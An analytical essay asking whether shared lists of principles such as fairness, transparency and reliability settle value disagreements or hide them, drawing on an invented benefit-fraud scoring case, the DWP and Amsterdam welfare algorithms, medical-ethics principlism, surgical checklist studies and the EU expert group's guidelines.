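# Do checklists of transparency, fairness and reliability resolve value disagreements or conceal them?

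## How a value word becomes a pass mark

Governments, companies and professional bodies often set expectations for a technology or a decision with an attribute list, which names the qualities it must have, such as transparency, fairness and reliability. Many of these lists are about artificial intelligence. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) reviews those that researchers, engineers' associations, a House of Lords committee and Google issued within about two years, and finds considerable overlap. People with very different politics can sign the same list. But before anyone can test whether a piece of software is fair, somebody has to decide what "fair" means for that software, what to measure and which result counts as a pass, and the people who signed may disagree about every one of those decisions.

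In an invented case, a city handles 10,000 benefit claims a year and wants software to pick out the ones staff should check. A check can mean a late payment, a demand for bank statements or a home visit. The finance department, the equality office, an association of claimants and the software firm all sign a statement that the software must be fair, transparent and reliable. Long-settled residents make 8,000 of the claims, and one in ten of these contains a serious error. Recent arrivals make the other 2,000, and one in five of these contains a serious error, perhaps because the forms are harder for them.

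Real officials face much the same task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, is testing a model that selects claims for review. Amsterdam built a similar tool, Smart Check, for welfare applications and abandoned it in 2023 after a live trial.

### Six choices between the word and the verdict

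The signatories begin by defining fairness. Philosophers distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from its conceptions, the specific interpretations people give it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that anyone choosing a measure should first defend a conception for the setting at hand. The finance department's conception is that software should treat like claims alike, so it must never receive a claimant's nationality, sex or age. The claimants' association thinks fairness depends on who is checked needlessly. If the firm deletes those three columns of data, the software meets the finance department's standard but may still fail the association's, because other data can stand in for the deleted columns. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, none of them a protected characteristic, yet Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the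 model and its results, found that the first version was almost twice as likely to flag people wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality.

Suppose the association's reading prevails. The parties now need a metric, a rule for turning the attribute into a number. The software flags 800 settled residents, 400 of them correctly, and 400 arrivals, 200 of them correctly. The firm argues that the software is even-handed because half the flags are correct in each group. The equality office divides the needless checks by the size of each group and gets 5 per cent of settled residents against 10 per cent of arrivals. Both calculations are correct. In Amsterdam's figures for its first model, a different group fared worse under each metric. When the model flagged a Dutch citizen it was wrong 39.6 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for non-citizens. But wrongly flagged people made up 13.7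 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent of the others. The city chose the second metric because of the harm an unfounded investigation does.

Publishing every metric would not have removed the choice. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that someone must still decide whether the numbers are acceptable, which means deciding which of them matters most for this use.

If the equality office wins, the firm adjusts the software, which then flags 300 arrivals and is right about 180. That spares 80 innocent arrivals a check each year and lets 20 more errors through. Needless checks fall on 6 per cent of arrivals and 5 per cent of settled residents, a ratio of 1.2. Whether that passes depends on the limit chosen. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the fairness of software that scores requests for an early payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It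 applies a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 is not "notable". A city that used this rule would put the adjusted software into service, while a city with a limit of 1.1 would send it back and caseworkers would go on picking claims by hand. In Amsterdam's live trial, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, which counted there as a sign of bias but would fall inside the British range.

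A generous limit can also keep the disagreement between the firm and the equality office out of the paperwork. Flags are now right 60 per cent of the time for arrivals and 50 per cent for settled residents, again a ratio of 1.2. With a limit of 1.25, the software passes on both the firm's metric and the equality office's, although neither side has changed its mind.

Someone also has to decide how much fairness counts against the other attributes. The finance department, which takes "reliable" to mean "catches errors", wants to catch those 20 missed cases, even though this would mean 80 needless checks on arrivals. It is defensible to set a minimum standard of fairness for every system, and also defensible to weigh fairness against everything else, as DWP did. Its model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 to staff as those aged 35 to 44, and referrals of the older group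 were right only 0.58 times as often. Both figures fall well outside DWP's own range. DWP promised to retrain the model but kept it running, citing "minimal concerns". It argued that the model was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud, that a human made every decision, and that legitimate claimants typically waited one extra day. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which draws on the department's internal documents and fairness analyses, calls the same model "riddled with algorithmic bias".

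Amsterdam is a weaker example of the opposite policy than it seems. The official in charge stopped the Smart Check trial over bias, but Smart Check had also turned out no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city never had to give up a tool that worked for the sake of fairness.

Transparency can be lost in the same way. The government's public register of algorithms contains a completed record for the British model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but seventeen fields, including those for the model's architecture and the data behind it, are marked "withheld" under an exemption in freedom of information law.

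The invented city also has to decide what evidence to require, and could accept a test on last year's files or insist on a live trial. Amsterdam did both and got contradictory answers. After its analysts reweighted the training data, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate in tests on past applications. In its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised more equal treatment than caseworkers gave on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the live trial, the model was biased again, this time against Dutch nationals. A city that accepted the first kind of evidence would have launched the model. Live trials have a drawback too, because real claimants have to serve as the test subjects.

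Missing data force a similar choice. DWP analyses a characteristic only when at least 70 per cent of claimants have supplied the information, so it could test the Advances model on just one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, age. It carried on, though another authority might have refused to proceed without figures for race and disability. When an MP asked in October 2026 for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, the answer gave no rates, only a statement that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Outsiders can seldom fill the gap. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of systems that public bodies use. IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, based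 its inquiry on the transparency record, reports by other official bodies and discussions with DWP about the fairness assessment.

The last step is sign-off. The British model's named senior owner is the head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the team that runs it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved Amsterdam's algorithm, Smart Check. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, wanted the experiment discontinued. It called the algorithm disproportionate, given that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The pilot went ahead. If the Council's approval had been required, no applications would have gone through Smart Check.

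Whoever signs at the end also inherits an objective that someone else set at the start. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. The invented city asked for software that finds overpaid claims. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the municipality did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance and had not applied, a question that fairness metrics for a fraud detector do not cover.

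### What "resolve" can mean

Suppose the invented city drops its software after a bad trial. The finance department is relieved because the flags wasted investigators' time, and the claimants' association is relieved because it thinks no city should score its poorest residents. They agree only on the verdict, meaning the judgment on this particular case, and next year's software will divide them again if it works. Something similar happened in Amsterdam. The official who stopped the pilot said he would have found the bias very difficult to justify, the Participation Council had objected on grounds of fundamental rights, and the project's manager wanted another twelve months. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes participants and experts who drew competing lessons.

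People can agree on reasons and still reach different verdicts. The equality office and the claimants' association both believe that needless checks should fall evenly, but they can still disagree over whether rates of 6 per cent and 5 per cent count as even.

Acceptance requires neither. The association may think a limit of 1.25 is wrong, lose the argument, and treat the decision as binding anyway while it campaigns for 1.1 at the next review. Acceptance usually shows in what the losers do. In Amsterdam the Participation Council stopped engaging with the project after six months, which is hard to read as acceptance.

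When a list has resolved nothing in any of these senses, it may have concealed the disagreement, moved it, or both. The disagreement is concealed if the parties do not know that they still disagree. On the day of signing, for example, the finance department assumes that everyone means "leave out nationality", while the association assumes that everyone means "spread the burden". The disagreement is moved if someone else decides it at a later step, as when an analyst at the software firm picks the metric. The two often occur together, but parties can also move a dispute openly, for instance by recording in the minutes that they could not agree what "fair" meant and left it to a technical group. Whittlestone and colleagues worry about the combination, because high-level principles can give the impression that a meaningful debate has taken place when they are "simply postponing it".

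The Amsterdam case is decent evidence that checklists move value disagreements, but poor evidence that they conceal them. Officials chose the fairness metric and wrote down their reasons, and the Participation Council knew that it disagreed. The elected city council, however, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the council was "being informed" when it should have had a vote.

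### Lists, checklists and procedures

People use "checklist" to mean three different things, which causes some of the argument over checklists. An attribute list names qualities. A checklist of steps names tasks, such as running a bias test or completing a data protection assessment, and a tick shows that somebody did the task, whatever the result. A decision procedure, such as a vote, an appeal or a ruling by an authorized official, produces a binding answer even when people still disagree.

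Whittlestone and colleagues call principles useful "as a kind of checklist", meaning a reminder of considerations to take into account, which is close to an attribute list. De Zwart's complaint is about steps. He said Amsterdam had completed its bias test, its human rights assessment and everything else the field recommends, and had still gone on with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". IJmker was asking for a decision procedure. She saw what counts as bias, or as justified profiling, as a matter for politics or ethics, "something you cannot put into a checkbox". All three could be right, since they are talking about different things. A defender therefore doesn't answer de Zwart by praising the list, or IJmker by pointing to the completed assessments.

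### Four positions

Defenders of shared checklists argue that the lists produce enough agreement to act on, because people can agree on a case without agreeing on the theory behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. If the defenders are right, people with different values should agree on verdicts more often with a shared list than without one. Their argument would be weaker if verdicts varied just as much with a list, or if people agreed only on cases that nobody had disputed.

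A second camp holds that shared lists hide disagreement. Supporting this claim requires showing that signatories read "fair" differently and that they believe they all read it the same way. If they knew about the difference and signed anyway, that would be evidence against the claim.

The claim that lists move disagreement into measures and thresholds is about who decides and when. It gains support when the outcome for claimants depends on choices made after the signing by people outside the original agreement. It loses support if the signed words leave so little room that separate groups working from the same list choose the same metric and pass mark, or if the signatories make the later choices themselves.

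Others think a fair procedure can work without agreement about what is right, because people who disagree can still be bound by a decision they had a proper part in making. It would support this view if those who lose comply and return to argue under the same rules, and count against it if they walk out. The view is also weakened if the dispute over what is fair restarts as a dispute over who gets a vote.

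## The case that shared lists secure enough agreement

Defenders of shared lists base their strongest argument on how judges who would never agree on a moral theory still decide cases together. According to Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the judges agree on who wins and on a fairly narrow explanation of why. If an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular, and they say no more about liberty or equality in general than the case requires.

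Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) give the example of protecting endangered species. Some people want it because they think humans owe something to nature, and others because an obscure plant may contain a medicine, but they can all vote for the same statute. People who have never thought about the purpose of punishment can likewise agree that a limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense and that Jones broke it.

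Speed is part of the attraction, since courts have many cases to decide. Sunstein also sees it as a form of respect, because people who have to go on living together do well to leave each other's deepest commitments alone when a case can be decided without them. And sometimes nothing more ambitious is possible. The lectures open with a remark by Stephen Breyer, who helped write the US federal sentencing guidelines, that the Sentencing Commission started from past practice instead of a reasoned scale of punishments because it couldn't do anything else. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, ask some friends to do the same, and see whether the lists match.

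Sunstein also calls an agreement incompletely theorized when people share an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. People know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and they favour racial equality but divide over affirmative action. The supporters of the endangered species law, by contrast, agree on a particular outcome without agreeing on a theory to justify it. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech lets a divided country write a constitution, and agreement on particular doctrines and practices lets people live under it afterwards.

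### Eleven commissioners

The classic evidence that people can agree on verdicts without agreeing on reasons comes from American research ethics. In the 1970s Congress set up a National Commission to say when scientists could experiment on human beings, especially vulnerable groups such as young children and prisoners. Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists, and the other six were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with them for several years, reports in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that many onlookers expected a confusion of rival opinions, and that one joked that matters of eternal principle would now be decided by a six-to-five vote.

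The commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on quite detailed recommendations, and they never split into scientists against the rest. Toulmin attributes this to their method of taking one difficult class of cases at a time and comparing it with clearer ones. For example, they were surer of what consent researchers should obtain before studying five-year-olds than of any principle behind that answer. But when they explained their reasons, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones, and "apparently, they could not agree why they agreed about it".

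This is one man's recollection, and Toulmin had a stake in it, since the experience led him and Albert Jonsen to write a book on casuistry, the practice of reasoning from case to case. Other committees have found cases less helpful. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, recounts how a hospital ethics committee spent two years on guidelines for giving blood to pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses, whose religion forbids transfusions. Some members thought that a pregnant woman had the same right to refuse as any other adult. Some physicians regarded the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience let her refuse. Looking closely at the case did not help, because the members disagreed about the case itself. Unable to agree on a verdict, they finally gave up on a policy. They could still agree on a description of the competing principles, so they wrote that and left the decision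 to patient and clinician.

People who disagree about both the verdict and the reasons may still settle on a policy. Benjamin's example is the Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on research with human embryos. Some people gave the embryo the moral status of an adult, while others thought mainly of infertility, miscarriage and congenital disease. The majority recommended allowing research only up to 14 days after fertilisation. Benjamin calls this a compromise and denies that it resolved the matter, because its supporters kept their own moral views and could try to reopen the question. It is closer to acceptance than to agreement on a verdict. But it gave Britain a policy, and the committee set the 14-day limit itself instead of leaving the number to someone else.

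### The wrong kind of agreement?

This evidence concerns what people can do with a case in front of them. People who sign a statement that software must be fair, transparent and reliable are agreeing on abstractions, usually before they have looked at any case. The commissioners started with cases and turned to principles afterwards. Toulmin even thought their appeals to principle did some harm, because they made the commissioners appear to outsiders to disagree more than they had in their discussions. He thought rules and principles have only a limited and conditional role in ethics, so it is hard to cite him in defense of a list of them.

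An experiment on the principles of medical ethics also poses a problem for defenders of shared lists. *The four principles* measured how much weight people gave, in the abstract, to avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, justice and telling the truth, and then looked at their choices in specific scenarios. Participants gave avoiding harm twice as much weight as any other principle, but the weights did not predict their choices. One explanation raised in the paper is that the scenarios may not have set the principles against each other sharply enough. If the result holds, two people could rank the principles identically and still disagree about how to treat a patient.

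The National Commission also wrote a list, because Congress had told it to look for basic principles. Its Belmont Report of 1978 names respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and pairs them with informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the selection of subjects. A discussion of ethics commissions published by the National Academies describes these principles as the basis for the commission's recommendations. That account is hard to reconcile with Toulmin's memory that people agreed first and found their principles afterwards.

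Toulmin later said, in a 2004 oral history interview recorded by the US Department of Health and Human Services, that the commissioners had been "too easily satisfied" with formulating the principles and had not thought enough about how to balance them in particular situations. If he is right, the eleven commissioners scrutinized the principles much less than the cases, which they worked through patiently.

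### Principles as a constitution

Defenders reply that this objection treats principles as rules. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, compares principles to a constitution, which offers general orientation and leaves communities to write standards for individual cases. He draws on a 2023 book by Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones, who say that a community "does the hard work to distill these principles into standards". On this view, people follow rules but weigh principles against one another, so an engineer who complains that "be transparent" doesn't say what to build is expecting a principle to be as specific as a rule.

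Toulmin used the same comparison in 2004, despite his doubts about principles. He said that the framers of the American Constitution did not know radio would exist, and that the Supreme Court has had to work out how its general terms apply to radio. He saw no need to rewrite the Belmont principles, because they describe features of human life that have lasted for thousands of years.

Shared lists have a good defence against the charge of vagueness. A text that has to apply to several generations of technology can't be very specific, and fewer people will sign a specific one. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Such a promise is precise enough to hold a company to, but it applies to only one sector and many people disagree with it.

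But the Constitution also created a Supreme Court, whose rulings bind people who dislike them, and an attribute list usually has no equivalent. Sunstein's own examples of agreement on abstractions show why this matters. After communism, Eastern European countries adopted constitutions with many abstract provisions, and sharp disputes followed over what these required. American legislators created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should provide "a margin of safety". Sunstein remarks that they left it to people who had not been parties to the agreement to make these phrases specific. The constitutional reply therefore defends the list as a beginning, and this defense depends on having a good way to get from the list to a decision.

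### How a principle becomes specific

Medical ethics has worked on that problem for longer than most fields. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress group its norms under four headings. *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (Beauchamp, 1994) explains them. Respect for autonomy means respecting people's capacity to make their own decisions, nonmaleficence means avoiding harm to others, beneficence means providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. Each is a firm obligation, but a conflicting one can override it. Beauchamp and Childress take all four from what they call the common morality, the norms that all reasonable people share.

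The approach has had fierce critics, including K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, but its founders never supposed that four headings could settle a case. *Compassionate Principlism* describes the two further methods they offer, balancing and specification. Balancing decides which norm should prevail in a particular case. Suppose a doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could step in, and she stays if the patient is likely to die without her. Specification, used mainly for policies, rewrites the norm itself to give more guidance to people who later face the same kind of case.

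The philosopher Henry Richardson worked out the idea in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). A specified norm must be the same type as the original, so a requirement remains a requirement. Anything that satisfies the new norm, read strictly, must also satisfy the old one. The new norm must also get its precision from details relevant to the old one, such as who must act, when, by what means and towards whom.

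*Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* retells Richardson's example of a severely malformed newborn whose parents sincerely want the child to be allowed to die without food and water. The doctors are committed to three norms that seem to conflict: it is generally wrong to kill innocent persons, doctors should generally respect parents' reasonable choices about their children, and they should generally act in the best interests of those in their care. Specifying these norms means working out what each should require in cases like this, rather than balancing them by asking which weighs most. For instance, if "reasonable" choices include only those that serve the child's interests, the norm about parents no longer conflicts with the norm about care, although the norm against killing still has to be specified. In *Moral Reasoning*, his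 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson writes that competing considerations can end up "not so much compared as transformed".

Beauchamp's example is closer to a checklist. A doctor who also does research owes future patients new knowledge and present patients the best care. A hospital could specify that doctors may not enrol their own patients in their studies. If it then finds that everyone would sometimes be better off with one doctor doing both jobs, it could specify further that a doctor may combine the roles only after telling the patient about both of them and any conflict of interest. This adds a new duty of disclosure, and Beauchamp willingly calls the process invention.

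### A letter refusing a loan

The same method can turn "transparency" into something a bank clerk could check. In an invented case, Marta opened a café eight months ago and asks her bank for £10,000. Scoring software turns her down, and the bank writes: "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." The bank has signed a statement that its software must be transparent. A working group of its staff and a consumer organisation might specify the word in stages:

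1. The bank should be transparent about its lending software.
2. When the software refuses an applicant, the bank should tell that applicant why.
3. The letter should name the facts about the applicant that did most to lower the score.
4. It should give them in words and figures that the applicant can compare with their own records.
5. If the bank suspects fraud, the letter should say only that the application failed a security check, and should tell the applicant how to have a member of staff review it.

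The second version settles who receives the information and what it is about. Without it, the bank could publish forty pages on how the software works and still leave Marta guessing. The third rules out a letter that is true but trivial. The fourth gives her a way to catch mistakes. The last deals with the conflict between informing customers and preventing fraud, because a bank that explains exactly what made it suspicious also teaches fraudsters what to avoid.

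Marta's new letter says that her business is less than a year old and that she missed a loan payment in March, but her bank statement proves she made that payment. The consumer organisation may support this letter because it treats Marta as someone who deserves an answer, and the bank's lawyer may support it because it will reduce complaints. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein admires, and they reached it by starting from a word on a shared list.

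The third version could have been different. The consumer organisation might have preferred a letter naming the facts that Marta could most easily change. That letter would leave out the age of her café, which she can't change, but it would mention that her credit cards are close to their limits, because paying them down would raise her score. It would help her to get a loan next time, whereas the third version helps her to understand and contest the decision. Both versions pass Richardson's tests, and both are recognisably about transparency.

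A defender can fairly call this progress, because two letters are easier to argue about than a word, and here the bank could print both sets of facts. But the method didn't settle the choice between them. Beauchamp answers that a good specification makes all of a person's norms and considered judgments support each other better, and he allows that either may have to change along the way. He also concedes that justifying any particular specification raises "tangled problems". People who begin with different judgments may end up with different sets of norms and judgments, each of them coherent.

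Beauchamp has a better argument against the suggestion that committees should drop principles and just compare cases. Suppose that one person will die without another's bone marrow. Facts about the two people cannot settle whether the second ought to donate unless somebody adds a value, such as a duty to save others by donating. The commissioners who compared hard cases with easy ones must therefore have shared some sense of which features mattered, even if they explained it differently. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* argues that casuistry and specification are strongly similar in structure and function. If so, Toulmin's evidence supports the defenders of shared lists after all, provided that the people who hold the list also work through cases.

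Medicine may be unusually well placed to give shared principles specific content. *Toward a Global Bioethics* explains that in Beauchamp and Childress's scheme the universal norms get this content from "particular moralities", which include religious traditions, professional practice and institutional guides. Doctors have had centuries to develop theirs. A familiar objection to borrowing the four principles for AI is that software development is very different from medicine. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* replies that the principles come from common morality and apply to engineers as much as to anyone. The reply is convincing about the principles, but it doesn't give engineers a professional tradition like the one doctors use to interpret them in practice.

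### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have tested what a checklist can do once its items are fully specified as steps. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut, and count the sponges and needles afterwards.

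In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the year, or the presence of observers, may explain part of the improvement.

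Checklists had much less effect when a whole health system adopted them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the records of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths was compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds to a 3 per cent rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but a halving like the one in the eight hospitals is not.

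Ontario's hospitals reported very high use of the checklist. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial accompanying the study that many teams had probably not used it properly, and that ticking a box protects patients only if someone performs the action. That explanation is plausible, but the study's data on deaths and complications can't confirm it.

Even if the more optimistic study is right, it shows only that a checklist can help people do what they already want to do. Surgeons, nurses and patients all wanted fewer deaths and no operations on the wrong leg before anyone wrote the 19 items. They did not have to decide whether fewer complications for one group of patients would justify more for another. The bank and the consumer organisation, by contrast, would still have to decide what Marta's letter is for before anyone could write a checklist for it.

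## The case that shared lists hide disagreement

People disagree about what counts as fair, and critics of shared lists think that a list of such words lets people sign without noticing the disagreement. The sponge count on a surgical checklist doesn't have this problem, because everyone in the operating room agrees on what counts as a sponge.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain why some arguments about words never end, even though nobody is confused. He imagined a sport in which every team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on swerve, and whichever team is playing best at the moment holds the title of champions. There is no rule for ranking the styles, so each team's supporters keep trying to win the others over. Gallie thought that people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way. He set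 seven conditions for a concept of this kind, and the invented city's benefit software shows how far "fair" meets them.

1. The concept expresses approval. To call the software fair is to recommend it.
2. People value the thing as a whole, but it has several parts. Fair software might treat like claims alike, spread needless checks evenly and leave claimants a way to object.
3. People can rank the parts differently without absurdity. The finance department puts like treatment first, while the claimants' association cares most about the needless checks.
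4. New circumstances can change the concept in ways nobody can predict. Few people in 1956 had to ask whether a machine was treating claimants fairly if it never saw their nationality but could guess it from other data.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an exemplar, an original achievement whose authority they accept.
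7. It is plausible that their continuing rivalry keeps that achievement alive or improves on it.

"Fair" easily meets Gallie's first four conditions. He added the exemplar and the useful rivalry to distinguish a real contest from a muddle in which people use one word for two things, and "fair" meets these conditions less clearly. No piece of software is the acknowledged model of fairness, though an impartial judge might be. Still, the city's dispute looks like more than a muddle. If the city replaced "fair" with "blind to nationality" and "even in its errors", the finance department and the association would still argue about which of the two it ought to want.

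Gallie's fifth condition is that people in his kind of dispute know they are in one, which is a problem for anyone who cites him to argue that lists hide disagreement. The finance department and the association did not know they were in a dispute on the day they signed, so the contest Gallie describes had not begun. If lists do hide disagreement, they do it by letting people sign without realizing that they disagree.

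### Headings without instructions

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made a related criticism of the four principles of medical ethics in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990). They thought a real moral principle sums up a theory and directs people to act. Anyone who accepts John Stuart Mill's principle and knows the facts, for example, should do whatever produces the most happiness. As a heading on a list, "justice" only reminds a doctor to think about who gets what and, as Whittlestone and colleagues put the objection, leaves the doctor to decide what is just. Clouser and Gert concluded that the four principles work as checklists of things worth remembering.

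A principle used as a reminder does no harm by itself, but Clouser and Gert worried about the doctor who consults it, decides on some other ground, and then believes that the principle decided the matter. Marta's bank could make the same mistake if a clerk decides to list the facts Marta could most easily change and reports that transparency required it. The bank and the consumer organisation may then never find out that they wanted the letter for different purposes.

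Clouser and Gert also complained that the headings borrow from different moral theories, such as Kant's for autonomy and Rawls's for justice, and that nothing explains how the theories fit together. Sunstein treats silence about theory as a courtesy among people who have to decide a case, while Clouser and Gert thought it would be better to state the disagreements openly. The two views are compatible if what matters is whether people know which disagreements they are leaving unstated, as Sunstein's judges usually do. Beauchamp's method of specification also answers much of the complaint, since a committee records its choice when it writes out who must tell Marta what. But a list can go into use without anyone doing that work.

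### What doctors have and developers lack

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Many had settled on principles closely resembling those of medicine, and he gave four reasons why these might work less well in AI than in medicine.

Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a legal and professional duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers owe their main duty to the company's shareholders, and their work has no equivalent of the patient. Mittelstadt argues that this makes ethical decision-making competitive rather than cooperative. Medicine also has a long history of correcting its ethical rules. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, required doctors to do what was best for patients, and later versions gave growing weight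 to what patients wanted. Abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to new rules. Developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history.

The other two differences concern what happens after everyone agrees on the principles. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and professional boards that turn "respect autonomy" into a decision about a patient, whereas developers have no proven method for turning principles into decisions. Doctors can also lose their licence for misconduct, a penalty software engineers usually don't face because they don't need a licence to work.

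Mittelstadt's most useful argument is that agreement on a principle does not justify the steps taken to apply it, so each step needs its own justification. If everybody accepts "fair" and a technical team turns it into a limit of 1.25 on the ratio between two groups' error rates, the team cannot defend 1.25 by citing that consensus, because it covered only the word. Mittelstadt draws on Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts to argue that vague words hide the points of conflict until people put those words into practice, and he warns against confusing "high-level compromise" with consensus.

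Mittelstadt may overrate what tradition does for doctors. The hospital committee that spent two years on blood transfusions for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses had a shared aim, a long professional history and a procedure, and still couldn't agree. He says only that an established profession is best placed to debate such questions, "if not resolve" them. His four differences are good evidence that developers will find it harder than doctors do to settle an open disagreement. But the comparison with medicine can't show whether the developers, or the people who signed the principles, were unaware of the disagreement.

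### Conflicts between the items

People can agree on what every principle in a list means and still disagree about which should take priority when two conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues cite the House of Lords committee on AI, which declared it unacceptable to use a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Some software can diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but may not be able to explain its results fully, and a patient might reasonably prefer the better diagnosis. The committee's rule implicitly ranks explanation above saving lives, and some of the people who would sign it would reject that ranking if it were stated openly.

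Whittlestone and colleagues recommend writing down the tensions between principles, such as the one between accuracy and explanation. For each tension, they want people to ask whether it is permanent or only reflects current technology, since better methods might one day provide both. They accept that some disagreements may never go away.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, media scholar Luke Munn (2022) calls the principles meaningless, isolated in an industry that mostly ignores ethics, and toothless. Under the Montreal declaration on responsible AI, for instance, developers should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, yet computing that helps people also adds to the emissions that harm other animals. Oil and gas companies promote AI in the name of sustainability. A company can define such words to suit a product it has already designed and then check off the principle. Munn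 also cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which telling software developers to consider their professional association's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions.

That experiment is evidence that a code may not change behaviour, but it doesn't show that the code has no meaning. Munn's strongest word is also hard to reconcile with the charge of concealment, because if "fair" meant nothing, it would have no rival meanings to hide. "Fair" does rule some things out. If a city sent inspectors to recent arrivals because an official disliked them, the finance department, the equality office and the claimants' association would all call that unfair. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, notes that other scholars have warned against letting criticism of companies' ethical window-dressing turn into criticism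 of ethics as such.

Raphael Max argues that people often mistake agreement on labels for agreement on content. In Max's view, a normative concept is useful for criticism only if it specifies what would satisfy it and what would fail to. This suggests testing a shared list by asking each signatory separately to name a system that the list forbids. If the answers differ, or nobody can name one, the signatories have agreed only on a label. Adding practical tools to the list may not help, since Ratti reports the criticism that practitioners tend to adopt such tools without examining the ethical assumptions built into them.

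### The red lines that became concerns

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members, and gave it nine months to produce ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, took on defining "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two held workshops and proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

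Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* reports that a leaked early draft listed red lines, uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". When the group, AI HLEG, published a draft for consultation in December 2018, the red lines had become "critical concerns". The members added that they had not agreed on how far these were concerns at all.

This kind of drafting meant that members on either side of a dispute could find a sentence to quote in the December text. In a passage on citizens' rights, the group wrote that governments should never systematically score citizens. A few pages later, it wrote that large-scale scoring of people's moral character by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy "especially" when it is disproportionate or lacks a legitimate purpose, which implies that some such scoring might be proportionate. In the paragraph on autonomous weapons,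 the group warned of an uncontrollable arms race and then noted that the weapons could reduce collateral damage. The draft also has ten requirements, including transparency, robustness and non-discrimination, which the group listed alphabetically to stress that all were equally important, and this meant the members did not have to rank them.

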